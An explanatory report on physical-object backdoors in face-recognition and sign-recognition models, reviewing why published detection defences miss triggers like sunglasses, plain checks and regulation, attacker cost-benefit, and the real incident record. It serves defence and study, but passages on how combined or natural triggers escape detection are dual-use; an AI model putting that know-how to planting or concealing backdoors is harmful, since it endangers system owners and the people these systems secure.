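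Neural Cleanse flagged ten of 60 models, assuming each figure reported for it covers ten models, one per target. Activation Clustering flagged 58 to 74% of the clean pictures, a larger share than it flagged of the poisoned ones, so deleting everything it flagged would have raised the proportion of poisoned pictures in the data.

Spectral Signatures found more than two fifths of the poisoned data, but removing those images and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Roughly 80 of the approximately 143 poisoned photographs remained alongside 428 clean ones. That is an injection rate of about 16%, which is still enough for the attack to work.

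STRIP looks more useful at a door. If it detects the sunglasses trigger 41% of the time and the tries are independent, an intruder who tries three times has a 79% chance of setting off at least one alarm. But Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to accept a 5% false alarm rate. With 200 legitimate entries a day, a guard would get about ten false alarms daily and might soon stop taking alarms seriously.

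*Natural Backdoor Datasets* repeated the tests on models trained with relabelled public pictures. The triggers included jeans, a doormat and a chain-link fence. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in 16% of the models. Activation Clustering found about 10% of the poisoned data, and STRIP detected 4%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but the attack's success fell by only 4% on average after retraining.

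A filter that finds most of the poisoned examples therefore isn't good enough. If a filter removes a fraction $d$ of them and the attack needs $k$ to survive, the attacker has to add

$$\frac{k}{1-d}$$

At $d$ = 65%, this is about three times as many photographs as without the filter. An attacker with enough photographs of sunglasses can probably supply them, though a person is more likely to notice the extra ones.

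### Why the defences missed them

Wenger and colleagues attribute the detection failures to the use of real objects as triggers. Their models were pretrained on many photographs and may well have already learned features that cover objects like sunglasses and scarves. The researchers found correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between neuron activity on clean images and on images with triggers. The two groups activated many of the same neurons, so a method that relies on their activating different ones fails. Images with a square of bright pixels are easier to separate from clean ones because the square resembles nothing in a normal photograph.

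The other two defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, fail for more specific reasons. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small pattern, but sunglasses and bandanas cover much of the face. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the tattoos were small and Neural Cleanse missed them every time. STRIP has trouble because it blends the picture with another one, which fades the object. The model may no longer recognise sunglasses at half strength over somebody else's eyes.

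The set-up of the experiments probably also hurt the methods that look for outliers. The target had about 43 clean photographs against 143 poisoned ones, so the poisoned pictures were the normal case. If the two groups are a distance $D$ apart and the poisoned share is $p$, their distances from the average are

$$\text{poisoned: } (1-p)\,D \qquad \text{clean: } p\,D$$

With $p$ = 0.77, the clean pictures are more than three times as far from the average as the poisoned ones. Spectral Signatures squares this distance, so their scores are about 11 times as high, and the software would tend to remove the target's real photographs first. This could also explain why Activation Clustering flagged so many clean pictures. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, poisoned pictures also outnumbered clean ones under the target label, because the injection rate was 20% over ten classes. So neither study shows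 how these methods would perform against 50 photographs of sunglasses hidden among 5,000 photographs of the target.

But the same methods can fail on digital triggers too, even when the poisoned examples are a minority. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, compared several defences on CIFAR-10. The table shows the model's accuracy on images containing the trigger. A perfect defence would bring this to about 87%, the accuracy on clean images.

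| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Khaddaj and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poisoned | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| False labels, 5% poisoned | 11% | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 42% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Activation Clustering had no effect on the attacks with false labels, and Spectral Signatures had little effect. The poor results on sunglasses are therefore only partial evidence that physical triggers are special.

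Inverse Self-Paced Learning nearly restored normal accuracy in all three cases in the table, though accuracy reached only 71% in another test with correct labels. The method assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean pictures. A photograph of a stranger in sunglasses, labeled with an employee's name, fits that assumption well because it doesn't help the model recognize the employee. The method might therefore work on the false-label attacks with real objects, but these experiments used only digital triggers.

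### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that no software can recognise backdoors in general. A classifier learns thousands of rules that each link a feature of an image to a label. A backdoor is another such rule, and nothing in the data marks it as malicious.

They give two examples from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. A model trained on the altered data tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added. Every poisoned picture was still correctly labelled, and some real cats wear hats. In the second, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture made a model label it "tennis ball". By most definitions the ball would count as a trigger, although no attacker had planted it. They also cite earlier work in which adding deer antlers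 made models more likely to classify a picture as a deer.

It follows that every defence has to assume something about the attack or about clean data, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort the existing defences by what they assume:

- Poisoned examples look different inside the network. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures depend on this, and other researchers have designed attacks that avoid it.
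- The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size. The hat breaks this assumption, as do sunglasses.
- Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean pictures. A suitable clean-label attack breaks this one, since its pictures are correctly labelled and can be useful for training.
- Clean data has enough examples of every feature that matters. Defences that rest on this can guarantee that no attack with fewer than a certain number of poisoned examples will succeed. But real datasets contain important features with only a few examples, and the guarantee covers very small numbers of poisoned ones if the model is to stay accurate.

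Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ measure how well the model does on pictures with a certain feature when $k$ training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A backdoor does well when the model gives the attacker's label. The success rate has to rise from almost zero to nearly 100% over a limited number of poisoned examples, so at some point each additional example must make a large difference. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57 pictures with pasted glasses raised the success rate to about 90%, an average of roughly 1.6 percentage points per picture. Few natural features have so much influence per example. Any that does would make an even better trigger, so the owner should want to know about it too.

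The idea is attractive for physical triggers because it doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, but it takes a lot of computation. To estimate the strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small models for each experiment, each on a random part of the data. They then removed the 10% of training images with the highest scores. The method can also fail when too many training examples are poisoned. In one test, half of the poisoned examples were enough to teach the model the backdoor, so adding another made no difference and the feature seemed to have no strength. Using smaller random samples solved the problem in that test. The staff database with 143 poisoned photographs might cause the same problem.

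The argument is correct, but only for software that has no information about the task. The owner of a face recogniser knows that a hat or sunglasses should never cause it to identify one person as another. That knowledge supplies the missing assumption. It also makes the attacker's intention less important, because an object that reliably causes the model to identify strangers as an employee is a security problem whether someone planted the rule or the model learned it by chance.

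### Searching with accessories

One defence uses this knowledge. Raj, Pal and Arora first published it in 2021 in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, although the current online copy of the paper dates from 2025. According to *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, it was the only defence designed specifically for physical backdoors by 2022.

The method first computes a pattern that pushes clean faces towards a suspected label, much as Neural Cleanse does but with an extra term that favours smooth shapes. The pattern may look like a greenish smear across the eyes. The software then takes pictures of real accessories and finds the position and size at which each best matches the pattern. It pastes each accessory onto clean faces and counts how many of those faces the network gives the suspected label. The method needs about 200 clean images and no examples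 of the attack.

The researchers trained 50 networks, each with a backdoor triggered by a different accessory, such as a hat, a mask or a bow tie. The search collection contained 50 accessories that were similar but not identical to these. The method's top five candidates included the right kind of object in the right colour in 74% of cases. A brute-force search, which pasted every accessory onto faces in many places and sizes, did so in 56%.

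Finding an object that sets off the backdoor matters more to a model's owner than identifying the exact trigger. The table shows how often each search found an object that worked on more than 80% of faces.

| Search | Guided search | Brute force |
|---|---|---|
| 50 accessories | 92% | 82% |
| 50 accessories and 101 unrelated objects | 96% | 84% |
| Backdoors that need two accessories at once | 80% | 10% |

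A simple brute-force search works surprisingly well when the trigger is a single object, and a company could run it on a product it has bought because it needs no access to the inside of the network. The search works poorly against combinations of objects. Fifty accessories make 1,225 pairs, each with many possible positions, and an attacker who chooses a red hat with a blue bow tie escapes the search nine times out of ten.

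Deciding whether an unknown network has a backdoor at all is harder. The researchers tested ten networks with backdoors and ten without. At the threshold of 80%, they report that the method detected 94% of the backdoors but also raised an alarm for half of the clean networks. If one network in 100 really had a backdoor, the share of alarms that were justified would be

$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.01}{0.94 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 2\%$$

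Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as unintended backdoors, which is plausible given the tennis ball. Le Roux and colleagues likewise found that an untampered system confused different people when they wore identical glasses. Such an alarm can't prove that a supplier planted a backdoor, but the owner can use it to identify which accessory to ban at the door.

These tests have two important limits. All the accessories were added digitally rather than worn in front of a camera. The collection also has to contain something close to the trigger, which is feasible for faces because people wear a fairly small range of things on their heads. It is harder for road signs, because the maker of a recogniser would have to think of every sticker, plant and piece of rubbish that might appear near a sign.

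### Asking vision-language models

General-purpose models that can describe pictures offer another way to bring in knowledge of the world. Wahida and colleagues asked five of them, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, whether a picture showed anything suspicious, such as a sticker, unnatural make-up or an accessory that looked digitally inserted. They counted a picture as poisoned if at least three of the five models flagged something.

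The test used 100 images from each of three collections, two of faces and one of everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The vote caught all the poisoned images and wrongly flagged between 1% and 6% of the clean ones. Voting mattered because single models could perform poorly. One model missed every poisoned image in CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged almost half of the clean images in a collection of celebrity photographs.

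The perfect detection rate comes from only 37 poisoned images, so the true rate of misses could easily be several per cent. More importantly, the triggers were digital patches and make-up added to the pictures by software. The instruction covered things that look artificial or out of place, and real sunglasses in an unedited photograph don't. A stricter instruction to report all sunglasses would find them, but it would also flag every innocent employee who wears them. That might be acceptable at a door, where the system can prompt people to take off their glasses, but it wouldn't tell the owner which training pictures were poisoned.

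Looking directly for false labels might work better for training data. Software could compare each face with the others under the same name, or count how often one accessory appears under each name. Wahida and colleagues did not test either method.

They also claim to repair every poisoned image. The software changes the pixels step by step until a classifier gives the correct label. This requires a classifier trained on clean data and the correct label for each image, and the owner of a poisoned dataset can't assume they have either. When the system controls a door, the correct label isn't available in advance, because the classifier is there to determine it. The permitted changes were also large, up to about two thirds of the full brightness range on one dataset. With that much freedom, software can make most classifiers give almost any answer, so a 100% repair rate is weak evidence that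 the trigger is gone.

### Plain checks

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI on the same problem, using the word "trojan" for a backdoor. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme began with detecting trojans in models and later put more emphasis on making them harmless. The report identifies the importance of redundant defences as a critical insight.

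Combining defences helps most when they fail for different reasons. Neural Cleanse detected the sunglasses trigger in 10% of models, and STRIP detected it in 41% of pictures. Even if their failures were independent, the two together would miss more than half of the attacks. Much simpler measures rely on different assumptions, and some may be more effective.

The most obvious is to have people check the labels. In the volunteer study the whole training set had about 571 photographs. At five seconds each, one person could look through them in 48 minutes and would find strangers in sunglasses under the target's name. For a large dataset the owner can check a random sample. If $m$ of $N$ pictures are poisoned and a reviewer looks at $s$ of them, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned picture is approximately

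$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^{s}$$

The umbrella attack on object detectors changed the annotations of 1,779 out of 118,287 images. A random sample of 200 images would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 images in a million were poisoned, a reviewer would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance, which would take about 42 hours at five seconds each. The work would be tedious, but a carmaker could easily afford it.

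A reviewer who sees a poisoned example may not recognise it, because large public datasets contain many accidental errors. If 1% of the labels are wrong by accident, the 30,000 pictures would contain about 300 ordinary errors and three poisoned ones. The reviewer would have to notice that those three share an object and a wrong label. A person annotated as a stop sign would probably attract attention, but a person without a bounding box would look like an oversight. Clean-label attacks get past this check completely because their poisoned pictures are correctly labelled.

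A trusted clean set is a collection of images that the owner has made or checked one by one. The owner can train a small comparison model on it and see whether the main model is unexpectedly bad at particular labels. This sometimes works because a backdoor can lower accuracy on clean images. Models in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* averaged 72% clean accuracy with a backdoor and 79% without one. But a sunglasses backdoor barely lowered accuracy in the volunteer study, and a clean set without sunglasses would never trigger it. Wenger and colleagues left out a defence called Fine-Pruning because it requires a trusted clean set, which their assumptions about the attack ruled out. That seems too pessimistic for a company that can photograph its own staff in an afternoon.

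The owner can address this gap by testing with common accessories. A few employees stand in front of the camera in different hats, scarves, masks and glasses, and the owner checks whether the system keeps misidentifying them as the same person. Accidental activation, a problem for the attacker, helps the owner here, because so many ordinary accessories set off the bandana backdoor that a tester would hardly need to guess the right bandana.

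A sunglasses trigger is harder to find. When the clean data included people with glasses, only one of 15 other pairs set off the backdoor. If each pair a tester tries has a one-in-15 chance of setting it off, trying ten pairs would reveal the backdoor about half the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take 44 pairs. A tester could try that many by pasting pictures of glasses onto faces, as in the brute-force search, but could still miss a backdoor trained to ignore similar pairs.

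A tester also has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Raj and colleagues used 80%, which would miss a backdoor that works on half of all faces. Such a backdoor may be enough for an intruder who can try several times. The TrojAI final report discusses how detectable backdoors with low success rates are.

Records of where each picture came from show who supplied a file and whether it has changed, and they make methods such as contributor tracking possible. They don't detect backdoors by themselves. For example, a false label from a trusted employee would pass every check of this sort.

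### What official guidance and EU law ask for

Government advice relies most on records. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends that organisations log the origin of their data and every later change in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. It also recommends that whoever changes a file digitally sign the new version. Organisations should verify data before they take it in, check for anomalies before each round of training, and ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that they know of no compromised data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced this non-binding advice on 22 May.

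Most of this advice would make outside tampering harder, especially tampering through the purchase of expired web addresses, which the document discusses at length. It is less helpful against the backdoors described here. For example, the document suggests that owners add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Photographs of bare faces would probably do little against a sunglasses backdoor, however many the owner added. The document also advises operators to suspect an attack when a model's performance changes abruptly, but a backdoor present from the start causes no such change until somebody uses it.

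The NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge that subtle edits which look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against. They call filtering training data for large general-purpose models a "best-effort endeavor" and say they can't yet prescribe exact methods for it.

The EU's AI Act goes further and makes protection a legal duty for some systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems start later. Its high-risk list includes remote biometric identification, such as a watchlist search in a public place, but not checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity. Cars fall under separate EU rules on vehicle approval, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. The article doesn't specify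 a test, so makers of the systems it covers have to decide whether to test for physical triggers such as hats and sunglasses.

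## Would an attacker choose this over a simpler attack, and has anyone done so?

An attacker who could plant a backdoor nearly always has other ways to get the same result. The table compares a physical backdoor with the main alternatives. Researchers have measured the reliability of backdoors and printed patches, but most of the other entries are rough judgements.

| Method | Access and preparation | Reliability | What bystanders see | Reuse |
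|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical backdoor | Training data or model, long in advance | High in experiments, untested on products | An ordinary object | Any system with the same model |
| Printed patch or computed glasses | A similar model and a printer | High on a known model, usually low on an unknown one | An odd pattern | Any copy of the same product |
| Mask, photograph or deepfake | Pictures of the victim | Depends on liveness checks and guards | Obvious at a guarded door, nothing online | One victim at a time |
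| Removing or covering a sign | None | Very high, unless the car has a map | A missing sign | Until somebody replaces it |
| Blinding a camera | Being near the camera | High | A fault or an alarm | Again for each camera |
| Bribing an insider | Money and a willing employee | High | Nothing unusual | Until the employer finds out |

An attacker targeting road signs has little reason to choose a backdoor over a crude method such as removing the sign. A missing stop sign affects every make of car, and human drivers too. The advantage of a backdoor is that people still see a normal sign, so nobody reports it. A backdoor also affects only cars with the backdoored model, which might suit somebody who wants to damage one manufacturer.

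Blinding a camera is more obvious than triggering a backdoor. A system can detect that it has lost its picture and then slow the car or sound an alarm, but a backdoored model gives no such warning.

The closest alternative is to bribe an insider for direct access, because planting a backdoor often requires an insider anyway. An employee who can add photographs to a staff database may also be able to enrol a stranger or lend them an access card. Paying an insider to plant a backdoor makes sense mainly if they work for a supplier and can't let the attacker in themselves.

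Against a face recognition system, the main alternative to a backdoor is to show the system someone else's face. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a test in which the biometrics firm iProov used common face-swap tools to pass the liveness check in a remote identity verification process. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reports that a team at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, carried out a physical evasion attack on a commercial face identification service. An intruder can also attack the device instead of the model. Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* describes security flaws in four products that control doors.

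### Printed patches on real cars

Printed patches are the attack most similar to physical backdoors, and researchers have tried them on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. The researchers called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

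Later tests on more cars were less favourable to the attacker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. Each attack uses a printed patch to stop the car from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the patches using two public detectors. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

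One car read both kinds of sign and the others read one kind each, which made 30 combinations of car, sign and patch. The attack never worked in 28 of them and worked all three times in the other two, both on the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers on models the attacker had no access to.

A patient attacker could beat the 6.7% average on the vulnerable car by renting the same model, trying the six patches in private and keeping one that works. He would then have an attack that succeeded three times out of three on that car, but no working attack on the other three cars.

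Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. After detecting a sign for only one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory until they passed the spot, even a minute after the researchers had taken the sign away. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work for the whole approach, whereas a fake sign only has to be detected once, briefly. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because every patch also failed on the car without it.

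The researchers calculated how much this memory would matter for an attacker who has the detector and can use it to compute the patch. They measured printed stop signs outdoors at up to 30 metres, then worked out how often the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach at 25 to 35 mph.

| Attack | Average success over all distances | Success at the worst distance | Sign hidden for the whole approach |
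|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

SIB can also produce fake signs, and the memory helps the attacker with these. The calculated success rate was 87.6% on the detector used to compute the pattern and averaged 64.2% across six others.

A backdoor that hides a sign would have the same problem with memory, and one that changes the sign's class might too, if the trigger is small. With the 640-pixel, 60° camera assumed earlier for the mug, a stop sign 75 cm wide is about 14 pixels wide at 30 metres, and a sticky note on it is one to two pixels wide. The car could read and store "stop" before the note was large enough to have an effect. Its response to a second, conflicting reading would depend on its software, and Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs.

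### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, asked whether an attacker needs to poison a model at all. They downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two that analyse code. They assumed the attacker has a copy of the model and a few sample inputs, but no access to training.

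They looked for a fixed rule $g$ that changes inputs so that the model gives them a chosen label. They counted a rule as a weakness if the model was otherwise accurate, $g$ worked on most inputs, and people would still classify the changed inputs correctly. In practice, they approximated the last condition by limiting the size of the change.

The search found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a weakness that nobody had planted let a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, send 93.8% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong label. A backdoor that other researchers had planted in a poisoned model used a patch covering 4.6% of the picture, which is harder to hide.

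This result shows that a fixed pattern can control an accurate model, as people who warn about physical backdoors claim. But it also means that an attacker with a copy of the model may have no reason to tamper with its training.

The practical danger is smaller than the number 315 suggests, though. Some of the changes replaced half of the picture with half of a picture from another class, and Tao and colleagues found it unsurprising that this changed the label. All the changes were digital. An attacker who printed one of the patches would be carrying out an evasion attack and would face the same difficulties as in the car tests.

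The attacker would also need the target's model or a similar one. Tao and colleagues computed patterns on three classifiers and tried them on five others trained on the same data, where most of the patterns succeeded more than 70% of the time. The makers of the four cars presumably used their own data, which may be one reason so few patches worked on those cars.

A computed pattern also tends to look strange. A guard may well question someone wearing it, so an intruder may still prefer a backdoor triggered by ordinary sunglasses.

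Owners can remove some of the unplanted weaknesses by training the model further on pictures with the patterns they find. On one classifier, this lowered patches' success rate from 95% to 27% and accuracy from 93% to 91%. If owners did this routinely, evasion would become harder and planting a backdoor relatively more attractive. But the same training can also remove planted backdoors with simple patches, though Tao and colleagues did not test it on worn objects.

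### When planting a backdoor would pay

The numbers below are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that an evasion attack succeeds 20% of the time, which lies between the 6.7% on the cars and the 51.6% in the original papers. Suppose also that a planted trigger works 95% of the time and that the owner's checks catch 30% of backdoors. If $p$ is the attacker's chance of reaching the training process, the backdoor is the better choice when

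$$p \times 0.70 \times 0.95 > 0.20, \qquad p > \frac{0.20}{0.95 \times 0.70} \approx 0.30$$

An outsider who picks a company at random probably has a chance well below 30% of getting poisoned images into its training data, since under 7% of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues said their training data was publicly accessible. For a member of the data team, the chance is close to 100%. So whether the attack is a good choice depends on the attacker's access to that data.

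Retrying after a failure helps an evasion attack more than a backdoor attack. If the backdoor never got into the model, or the owner has removed it, wearing the same sunglasses again achieves nothing. The table assumes that evasion attempts are independent and that the attacker needs only one success.

| Attempts | Evasion succeeds at least once | Backdoor succeeds at least once, if the attacker reaches training | Chance of access needed for the backdoor to be better |
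|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 67% | 30% |
| 3 | 49% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 67% | 70% | 96% |

In the tests on cars, every patch worked either all three times or never, which suggests that attempts are often far from independent. If a failed patch always fails again, evasion stays at 20% however often the attacker tries, and the backdoor needs only about a 29% chance of access. Assuming independence fits an attacker who can vary the pattern, the angle or the light between attempts.

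Cost matters too, since planting a backdoor takes a lot of work before the first use. Suppose that it costs ten times what one success is worth, while evasion costs nothing. With a 50% chance of access, the backdoor brings on average 0.13 more successes per use:

$$0.5 \times 0.665 - 0.20 \approx 0.13$$

The attacker would then need about 76 uses to recover the cost, or 22 if access were certain. A burglar who wants to enter one building once has little reason to use this attack, but a smuggling ring that passes the same kind of camera every week might find it worthwhile. Each use leaves another wrong classification in the records, though, and the owner may find the backdoor before the attacker recovers the cost.

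A state can ignore much of this because its intelligence service can pay the cost, place somebody at a supplier and wait for years. The service may also care less about how many times the attack succeeds than about making many cameras miss the same people on one occasion. However, its resources also improve the alternatives. If it stole a copy of the model and this raised the success rate of evasion to 60%, the backdoor would be better only if the chance of access exceeded about 90%.

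Someone who can replace the model file may prefer to put ordinary malware in it. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes how researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid ransomware inside a copy of ResNet18, a common image recognition network. An intruder who controls the computer behind a door camera can probably open the door without showing the camera a trigger.

This kind of access may be fairly easy to get. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a search by Trend Micro that found more than 8,000 private software repositories exposed on the internet. About 70% of them let outsiders change the contents, and those Trend Micro examined held over 1,000 AI models. In another case, a researcher set up accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the names of real organisations. Employees asked to join, and he could then replace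 any models they uploaded. Both cases make a poisoned model more plausible than one would expect from the survey figures on training data, although neither Trend Micro nor the researcher planted a trigger.

### The incident record

Physical backdoors have worked in many experiments, but they don't appear among the best-documented real attacks on image recognition. Those attacks mostly used simpler methods.

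The most costly example is a tax fraud in China. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people hijacked the camera that a local government's tax system used for face recognition. They created a shell company, sent out false invoices from 2018 and collected $77 million. They did not need a poisoned model or a computed pattern, because they controlled the image the system received.

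ATLAS lists two other similar incidents. In one, the makers of fake login pages altered company logos by hand, and one image classifier in a commercial detection product failed to recognise the logos. The rest of the product still caught the pages. In the other, a criminal group called ProKYC sold a tool that makes false identity documents and matching face videos to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. These cases fit the view of Grosse and colleagues that real attackers seldom need methods as complex as those in academic papers.

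Data poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, but the term covers much more than backdoors. *Case Studies Page*, an early list of attacks on machine learning, includes attacks on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. Neither attack involved a trigger in front of a camera. An earlier survey by Grosse also found cases of poisoning in industry.

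MITRE grades the evidence for each technique in its catalogue. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the lowest grade, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in research. The highest, "realized", means that real attackers have used it. In the July 2026 version of the catalogue, evasion and poisoning of training data are both "realized", while poisoning a model is "demonstrated", the middle grade. PromptRiskDB's *Insert Backdoor Trigger* also lists putting a trigger in front of a backdoored model as "demonstrated". The "realized" grade for data poisoning therefore isn't evidence that criminals have used physical backdoors.

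The catalogue also mixes crimes with tests by researchers. Of 12 consecutive case studies added between March and November 2025, MITRE labels eight as exercises and four as incidents. The incidents are the altered logos, ProKYC, the theft of passwords for language models and malware in model files on Hugging Face. The malware gave an unknown attacker control of any computer that loaded the files, but did not teach an image classifier a hidden rule.

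### What the lack of known cases can show

ATLAS relies on people to notice and report attacks, and a physical backdoor would be unusually hard to notice. Every face recogniser sometimes confuses two people, and every detector sometimes misses a pedestrian, so a successful attack would look like an ordinary error in the log. The attacker can take the trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, away with him, and a later update may replace the model before anyone examines it.

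Malware in a model file is easier to recognise as an attack than a backdoor is, because the file runs commands that a model doesn't need. An owner who finds that sunglasses cause false matches may still not know whether somebody deliberately trained the model to make them.

Suppose that the chance of anyone recognising and publishing a particular attack is $q$, independently of the others. After $k$ attacks, the chance that the public has heard of none is

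$$(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ = 5%, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten successful attacks would become public. A 95% chance of at least one public case would require 59 attacks, or 299 if $q$ = 1%. These values of $q$ are guesses, but with either one, a lack of known cases is much stronger evidence against hundreds of attacks than against a handful.

The value of $q$ also depends on the attack. A fatal crash leads to an investigation, and a gang that uses the same door every week leaves many entries under one employee's name. Someone who walks past a watchlist camera once leaves almost no evidence, because the system raises no alert. The record is therefore more reassuring about crashes and repeated crimes than about spies who use a backdoor once.

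Owners could raise $q$ by saving the picture and the model version whenever a serious error occurs. An investigator could then edit the sunglasses out of the picture, rerun that version and see whether the answer changes. A change would show that the sunglasses caused the error, but the investigator would still need the training data or the supplier's records to find out whether somebody had planted the rule.
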